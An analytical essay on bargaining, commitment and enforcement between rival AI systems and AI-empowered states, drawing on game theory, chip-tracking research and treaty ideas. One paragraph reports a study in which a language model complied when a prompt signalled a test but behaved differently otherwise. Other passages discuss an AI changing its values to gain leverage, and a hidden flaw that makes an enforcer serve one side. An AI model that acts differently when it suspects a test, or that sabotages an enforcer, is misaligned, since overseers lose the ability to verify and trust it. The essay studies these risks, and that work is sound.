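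There are other reasons to distrust the rule that boldness helps a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016) argue that the rule is "highly fragile". It holds when one bargainer is more averse to risk than another in every comparison, but can fail when this is true in almost every comparison. In Osborne's model of bargaining as a war of attrition, where the parties don't know each other's values, a bargainer may want to seem more cautious than it is. An AI system that made itself fond of risk would therefore be relying on a particular model of how its rival bargains.

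An agent that could make itself stop valuing half a prize could presumably also make itself refuse lotteries, like a believer who won't let a coin toss decide who owns a shrine. But war is a gamble too, so an agent that disliked all gambles would be more willing to settle. The tactic would work only if the agent rejected agreed lotteries but accepted the gamble of war. People sometimes seem to feel this way, so such values are possible. They would remove the one peaceful solution that Powell's proof leaves for an indivisible stake.

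### When both sides do it

B can also change its values. Suppose both sides start with linear values and each can adopt a squared curve before they bargain. The table shows the results measured by their original linear values, with A's result first in each pair (author's own calculation).

| Who adopts the squared curve | If they can only divide | If they can also draw lots |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
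| Only A | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Only B | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| Both | 0.48 and 0.32 (war) | 0.56 and 0.44 |

If draws are possible, changing is a mistake whatever the other side does. It costs A about 0.05 and B about 0.03.

Without draws, each side wants to be the only one that changes. If A has already changed and B knows it, B does better by keeping its old values and taking 0.35 than by changing and fighting for 0.32. The same is true of A if B has changed first. This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

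If neither can see what the other has done, war is quite likely. A does better to change unless it thinks B is more than 91 per cent likely to be changing too. For B, the threshold is 76 per cent. The thresholds are this high because the war in this example isn't very destructive, and losing a fifth of the prize is only slightly worse for either side than giving in. A more destructive war would make both more careful.

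Schelling described the same problem in bargaining by letter. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. When two people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins. If they bargain by post, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible. Someone who is known to be out of reach has an advantage, because the other side's letter can't stop them from signing.

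*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) presents a similar model for AI systems and counts a change of values as a kind of commitment. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each choose a "program", a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Before either has settled on a program, they can commit to parts of it, improve their ability to make commitments, or decide whether to watch what the other is doing. Bargaining starts once each knows the other's final program. If they have committed to incompatible demands, such as 50 per cent and 70 per cent, each does what it has planned for that case, which may be to fight.

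Alice may have good reason to avoid learning what Bob has committed to. Suppose she is working on a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Before she does, Bob might lock in a high demand, expecting her to give way when she learns of it. He has less to gain from this if she visibly makes herself unable to learn of it. But Bob can do the same, and then both may commit without knowing what the other has done.

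DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information and commitments that the other side can't fully trust. It also doesn't assume that the two systems will find an equilibrium or predict each other correctly. That seems wise, because each system might conclude that it was moving first, and they would find out that they were both wrong only when it was too late to retreat.

### Refusing to reward the change

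B can try to make the tactic unprofitable. In the running example, it could announce that it will never give A more than 0.58, the share A would have received with its old linear values. If A switched to squared values, it would insist on at least 0.62, so the switch would now lead to war, which is worth only 0.48 by A's original values. If A believes the announcement, it keeps those values.

The announcement has to come before A changes, because afterward B gets 0.35 by giving way and only 0.32 by keeping its word. Schelling makes the same point about threats. Being stubborn or unreachable can deter someone from making a threat, but being "out of town" doesn't help once the threat has been made.

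B also has to know what A's values used to be and why they changed. A party that has always regarded a shrine as indivisible isn't using a tactic, and refusing to give it more than a party with ordinary values would get would cause a needless war. Similarly, someone who buys out a cruel farm has to work out whether the owner opened it to get the buyout money. Records of how developers trained an AI system could help if rivals could trust those records.

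Conditional commitments let B be more selective. One of the simple programs in DiGiovanni's model demands everything if it can prove that the rival would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. B's program could instead offer ordinary terms to a rival that had kept its values and refuse to offer more to one that had changed them to get a better deal. A July 2026 version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that a program may also take into account whether the rival checked that program before committing. B could then refuse to reward a rival that had deliberately avoided checking.

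Developers could act before a dispute arises. DiGiovanni suggests putting strong norms of impartiality into a model spec, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave, and letting outsiders audit it. A rule that treats both sides alike is easier to accept before anyone knows which side will be stronger. But the rule would restrain only the developer's own systems, so a rival without such a rule might take advantage of them.

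### Making a clash less costly

Two committed systems could still clash, so some researchers have looked for ways to limit the damage. One is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. In the earlier example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Bob could hand the negotiations to an AI system that cares just as much about preventing the manufacture of some harmless object, such as small blue spheres. Alice could then threaten to make blue spheres instead. The system would be as likely to pay as before, but if it refused and she carried out the threat, no animal would suffer.

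This works only if Alice is at least as willing to make the new threat as the old one. Carrying out the threat involving the spheres must take no more of her resources than mistreating animals would, and she has to believe that Bob's system really has the goal of preventing it. The system also has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to the new one more readily, Bob would lose more resources, and if it gave in less readily, Alice would go back to threatening the animals. DiGiovanni mentions fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a way to give an AI system a surrogate goal.

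A surrogate goal is one way to achieve a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the bargaining would have turned out. In the running example, A and B could bargain exactly as before but agree to draw lots at the odds of war if the talks fail. Whenever they would have fought, they would instead hold Powell's draw, which is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

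The improvement is safe for B only if both sides bargain exactly as before, as though failure still meant war. If A instead bargains knowing that failure means a harmless draw, it has no reason to accept less than 0.6, and B's share under Nash's rule falls from 0.42 to 0.40. People would find it very hard to ignore the change, but developers might be able to train AI negotiators to do so.

Each side can also keep its firm demand but add a clause for when the demands clash, which DiGiovanni calls a "conditional renegotiation wrapper". Suppose that A and B keep their linear values but bind themselves to demands of 0.65 and 0.51. Giving in would leave A with 0.49 or B with 0.35. If both have a matching clause, it could give each side slightly less than it would get by giving in. Neither would then prefer a clash to giving in, but both would still do better than in a war. They would have to leave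 about a sixth of the prize unused (author's own calculation).

A reader of DiGiovanni's post proposed graded penalties with a similar effect. Each side destroys anything the other takes beyond the share its own demand leaves for them, plus another half point for every point by which it ends up short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 per cent instead of losing everything. If both demand 55 per cent, each gets 35 per cent, and if both demand two thirds, they get nothing. Small misjudgements therefore no longer lead to total loss, but a system that insists on nearly everything still has a great deal to lose.

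## What could hold AI systems to a settlement?

Most lasting settlements over something valuable have depended on a stronger power or a balance of power, and rivals with advanced AI may have neither. AI might provide a substitute, because people can copy software, inspect it and bind it to agreed rules in ways that were never possible with a government. But someone would still have to check that the software does what its owner claims.

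Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* sorts the ways in which AI systems could make their promises believable.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each system reads the other's code or goals | Large neural networks are hard to read |
| Central verifier | A far more capable system judges whether each side is sincere | It may use more resources than the extra cooperation is worth |
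| Chains of trust | A and C both trust B, who vouches for each to the other | It depends on who happens to trust whom |
| Automatic devices | A simple mechanism reacts to set events | It can't express complicated deals and may react to false alarms |
| Delegation | A party sends an agent with different incentives | The other side still has to verify the agent |
| Repeated dealings | Breaking one deal puts later ones at risk | A system that is honest over small stakes may not be honest over large ones |

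Leskelä expects that, except with automatic devices, AI systems will find promises easier to prove than threats, because the target of a threat has no reason to help verify it.

### Growing in step

Two powers could agree to keep their relative strength constant as both grow, and to answer each small breach with a small punishment. Forethought's three conditions for this to work are that each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. For example, if a party values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, losing 1 per cent of its income in every later year outweighs a one-off gain of up to 19 per cent of a year's income.

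A partition leaves some room for error. Suppose that in the running example A holds 0.58 of the prize and B holds 0.42. A gains by attacking only if its chance of winning rises from 60 per cent to above 72.5 per cent. If its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total forces, A would first have to increase its forces by about 76 per cent relative to B's. Inspectors would have six years to notice if A secretly grew 10 per cent a year faster than B, but only ten months if it doubled its relative strength every year.

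Rivals can make a settlement more likely to hold by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation. Forethought suggests that each AI power could similarly leave its rivals a way to disable its systems.

The agreement fails if one side can build up in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors could enforce limits on AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to work at known sites, and new chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies can make them. Existing chips that nobody has declared are harder to find. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace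 many of the rest but would still leave something like a million unaccounted for.

A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that its owner is actively hiding. Detection will get harder as better algorithms let smaller sites do more.

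### Renegotiating in stages

Rivals who can't foresee the distant future could make a deal that covers only the near future. In Forethought's example, a first deal covers resources that will be useful within 20 years, and the parties promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty similarly allowed for a review after 30 years. A short deal limits the harm from bad terms, and the parties only have to verify compliance until the deal expires.

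The weakness is that the next deal will reflect whatever power each side has by then. If A and B share the gains from peace equally, A gets 0.58 of the prize when its chance of winning a war is 0.6, but 0.74 when its chance is 0.8. Each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth 0.8 per cent of the prize, so both sides have a reason to build up their forces during the term, and the first deal may collapse before it expires. They could keep the old terms in force until both accept new ones, but this wouldn't stop the stronger side from threatening to walk out.

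### Systems that bind their own side

A party could instead give an AI system the power to enforce the deal even against that party's wishes. Forethought describes two versions. In one, A's system punishes a breach by B even when punishment no longer benefits A. The Soviet "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear missiles with little human involvement, was a crude version of this. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. In the other, A's system damages A's own assets if A breaks the deal.

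*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder restriction, under which a state's AI agents follow its orders unless an order would violate a particular treaty. A government that relied on such agents for most of its military and economic work would find the treaty hard to break. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) similarly treats an AI that can't betray its partner as a commitment device. Others can rely on the AI without knowing what its owner wants, if they can identify the system, but the restriction doesn't constrain them in return.

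Ordinary promises are much weaker. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. The country's aims might also change once domination became possible, or once new people took office. Patell and Guest therefore distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination very difficult or impossible. They think restraint would be hard to prove if everyone were certain the United States would gain such power, but easier if rivals were unsure.

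B still has to know that A's system works as described and that A can't replace it. Testing the system's behaviour isn't enough. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish how a model will act elsewhere if it can pick up signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model that complied perfectly when a prompt clearly signalled a test but behaved differently when the signal was only implied. Inspectors would therefore need information from inside the model, which its owner may want to keep secret.

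Researchers are looking for ways to check AI systems without exposing such secrets. One approach is confidential computing, in which a chip protects a program from outsiders and can certify what it ran. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that the technology didn't yet work across several AI chips, and companies train frontier models on hundreds or thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. The record would be evidence of what the computers did, but inspectors would still have to decide whether that broke the rules. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that chips draw to check owners' claims about what the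 chips are running.

If systems could read each other's code, they could in principle cooperate without an outside enforcer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses two programs that do this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, even if the opponent is a different program. In either case, neither player gains by switching to another program.

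Practice has been less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can now write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such models have been deceptive as well as cooperative, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an owner can change code after it has been inspected.

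Automatic punishment is also dangerous because a false alarm can trigger it even when it works as designed. If each of two systems had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every year, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 years would be 33 per cent. Small, graded punishments would make such mistakes less harmful.

### An enforcer that both sides build

The United States and China could build a new military together instead of verifying each other's forces. Forethought imagines an impartial one, strong enough to deter either country and run by AI systems that must follow the terms of the deal. Each side could watch the construction from the start. The danger is that whoever secretly gained control of this military would win everything. Forethought hopes that a jointly designed AI enforcer could be tamper-proof and easy to verify, which no human world police could be.

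The central verifier in Leskelä's taxonomy would be less dangerous because it would only judge whether promises were sincere and would need no army. But it might have to be vastly more capable than the systems it judged. Leskelä points out that scientists still can't predict the behaviour of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, even though they have its wiring diagram. One reader objected that scientists know which of the worm's neurons connect but not how strongly, while AI rivals could give the verifier complete copies of their models. The comparison is therefore too pessimistic, although a copy doesn't reveal what an AI has already started elsewhere.

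### One successor for both sides

Two AI systems could also build a third that pursues both their goals, and hand everything over to it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this to a merger of two companies. Trading partners have to keep enforcing contracts, but AI systems that merge only have to check their successor while they build it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than verifying what an existing AI was running, and that any society of AI systems might therefore merge into a singleton.

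The handover needn't leave either side exposed. They could build the successor at a jointly monitored site and program it so that, if either side fails to hand over its resources, the successor acts just as the other would have done alone, and neither would then gain by withholding its resources.

They would still have to agree on how much each side's goals count. The usual method is to maximise a weighted sum:

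w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B).

If both sides value a share at its square root, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give A about 60 per cent of a divisible prize. But if both value it linearly, any weight above 0.5 gives A everything, because moving a unit from B to A always increases the weighted sum. One side can also get everything when the stake is indivisible. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. An equally weighted successor would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. The two could instead draw lots and build a successor that pursued the winner's goal.

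Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AI systems find a safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Opening the safe is worth 3 to each, and trying a combination costs 2. Alone, each would try its own combination, because the expected value of 2.7 exceeds the cost. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination only a 45 per cent chance, so it would try neither, because the expected value of 1.35 is less than the cost.

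Critch and Russell (2017) found a better rule in *Servant of Many Masters*. They illustrate it with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27. A robot that gave fixed weights to their interests couldn't offer both of them 27.

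Critch and Russell proved what a successor must do if no other policy is to be better for one party without being worse for the other, as judged by each party's own beliefs. It must use each party's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the successor later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 90 to 10. A second such success for Alice would make them about 99 to 1. Influence therefore moves towards whoever predicts better, and both accept this in advance because each expects to be right. If they have the same beliefs, the weights never change, as in an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

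A bet could turn a disagreement into a reason to settle. Suppose A and B are each 90 per cent sure of opposite answers to a question that later evidence will decide. If they agree to give an indivisible stake to whoever is right, each values the deal at 0.9 of the stake. A lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war would be worth only 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. But one of them will be wrong, and Critch and Russell warn that both must still be willing to uphold the contract once the evidence is in. A successor that already held all their resources wouldn't need their consent, though either party could gain by interfering with the evidence it saw. Critch and Russell's theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

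Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, prefers a single joint system to several systems that bargain in compatible ways. A joint system would remove the need for AI systems to bargain with each other, and its creators would find it harder to back out. But the developers would have to run an organisation together, and Torges knew of no case in which rivals had merged to solve such a problem. They had usually agreed on common standards instead.

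### What each settlement requires

Enforcement is easier when both sides have something to lose. Suppose a device takes everything from a party that breaks the settlement and wins the war, but works only some of the time. The table shows how reliable the device would have to be in the running example (author's own calculation). The partition gives A 0.58 and B 0.42, and the rotation, as before, gives A three years and B two.

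| Settlement | If the balance of power stays the same | If A becomes sure to win a war | If B becomes sure to win a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | No device needed | 28% | 48% |
| Rotation | No device needed | 29% | 54% |
| Single draw | 100% | 100% if A lost the draw | 100% if B lost the draw |

The loser of a single draw has nothing left to lose, so the device that enforces the result must never fail, unless it can also impose a penalty beyond the stake. However, it may be needed only until the winner has taken control. A partition needs protection for as long as it lasts, and a device with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year will probably fail at least once within 70 years.

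A partition is more likely to hold if both sides grow at the same pace, because each stays strong enough to punish the other for breaking it. A rotation also needs a check at every handover that the outgoing side hasn't kept hidden forces or copies of AI systems. A lottery probably needs a joint enforcer or successor, and the parties should hand over their weapons before the draw, while neither knows who will lose.

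### Could enforcement lead to a permanent singleton?

If such devices worked well, rivals might agree to form a singleton instead of fighting to become one. Nobody could hold states to their promises, so they have stayed armed, and declining powers have sometimes attacked rising ones, a pattern called the "Thucydides trap". Within a country, the state makes contracts credible by punishing people who break them. Some governments have created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. AI systems that reliably followed agreed rules might serve as such an enforcer for great powers.

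The argument continues that small agreements would lead to larger ones. Once rivals trusted an enforcer with some of their weapons, they could save money by giving it more, and each might prefer to rule out future challenges permanently. Even if their goals were incompatible, they could agree to a weighted lottery. The resulting singleton could last indefinitely, though it would need a monopoly only on force.

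A might hide a flaw in the enforcer that later made it serve A. B could look for the flaw, but B's tools might have flaws too, so no check would be complete. The rivals may not need complete certainty to settle, though. Suppose each side sees a probability s of being left with nothing because the enforcer secretly serves its rival. A then needs a share of at least 0.48/(1 − s), and B needs at least 0.32/(1 − s). Some division satisfies both as long as s is no more than 0.2, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy.

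That reply is convincing for rivals who expect a devastating war, but not for parties that value resources linearly and are competing for space. If war would destroy only a thousandth of the prize, they could accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of sabotage.

Power may also shift faster than the parties can build trust. Rapid progress would put more pressure on them to settle, but also give the side falling behind more reason to attack. AI may not make agreements enforceable before it gives one party a decisive lead.

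Leaders may also refuse to hand over their weapons. But by then they may depend on AI to run their armed forces, and the systems they trust may recommend the deal. They would also have to weigh the deal against the alternative, which might be war or complete defeat within months.

A deal that every leader accepts could still be terrible for everyone else. It would reflect the balance of power on the day they signed it. If AI systems were loyal to leaders personally rather than to their countries, a few people could divide control of the future among themselves, and whatever system enforced the deal would protect that division permanently.

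### Before anyone knows who is ahead

Powers with diminishing returns to resources gain most from a deal while the odds are close to even. Torges gives another reason to negotiate early. People who can't tell which terms would favour them will mostly care about reaching some agreement. More capable negotiators could work out exactly what each proposal was worth to them and hold out for the best one. They might first have to agree on what counts as fair, which could itself become a dispute. Forethought adds that a deal made at nearly even odds would probably leave power less concentrated, with more room for moral trade.

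The main argument for waiting is that people might sign away resources for too little, as happened in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. An early deal over space would also depend on enforcement devices that nobody had tested.

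Forethought still favours early power-sharing deals between great powers, with safeguards, though it considers them the hardest to achieve. Some of the preparation carries much less risk than dividing the future. If governments began tracking every new AI chip now, any hidden site would have to rely on chips made before tracking began. Each year of delay increases the number of chips that somebody could hide. Tracking chips doesn't commit anyone to a particular share of the future, so rivals could start before they agree on anything else.
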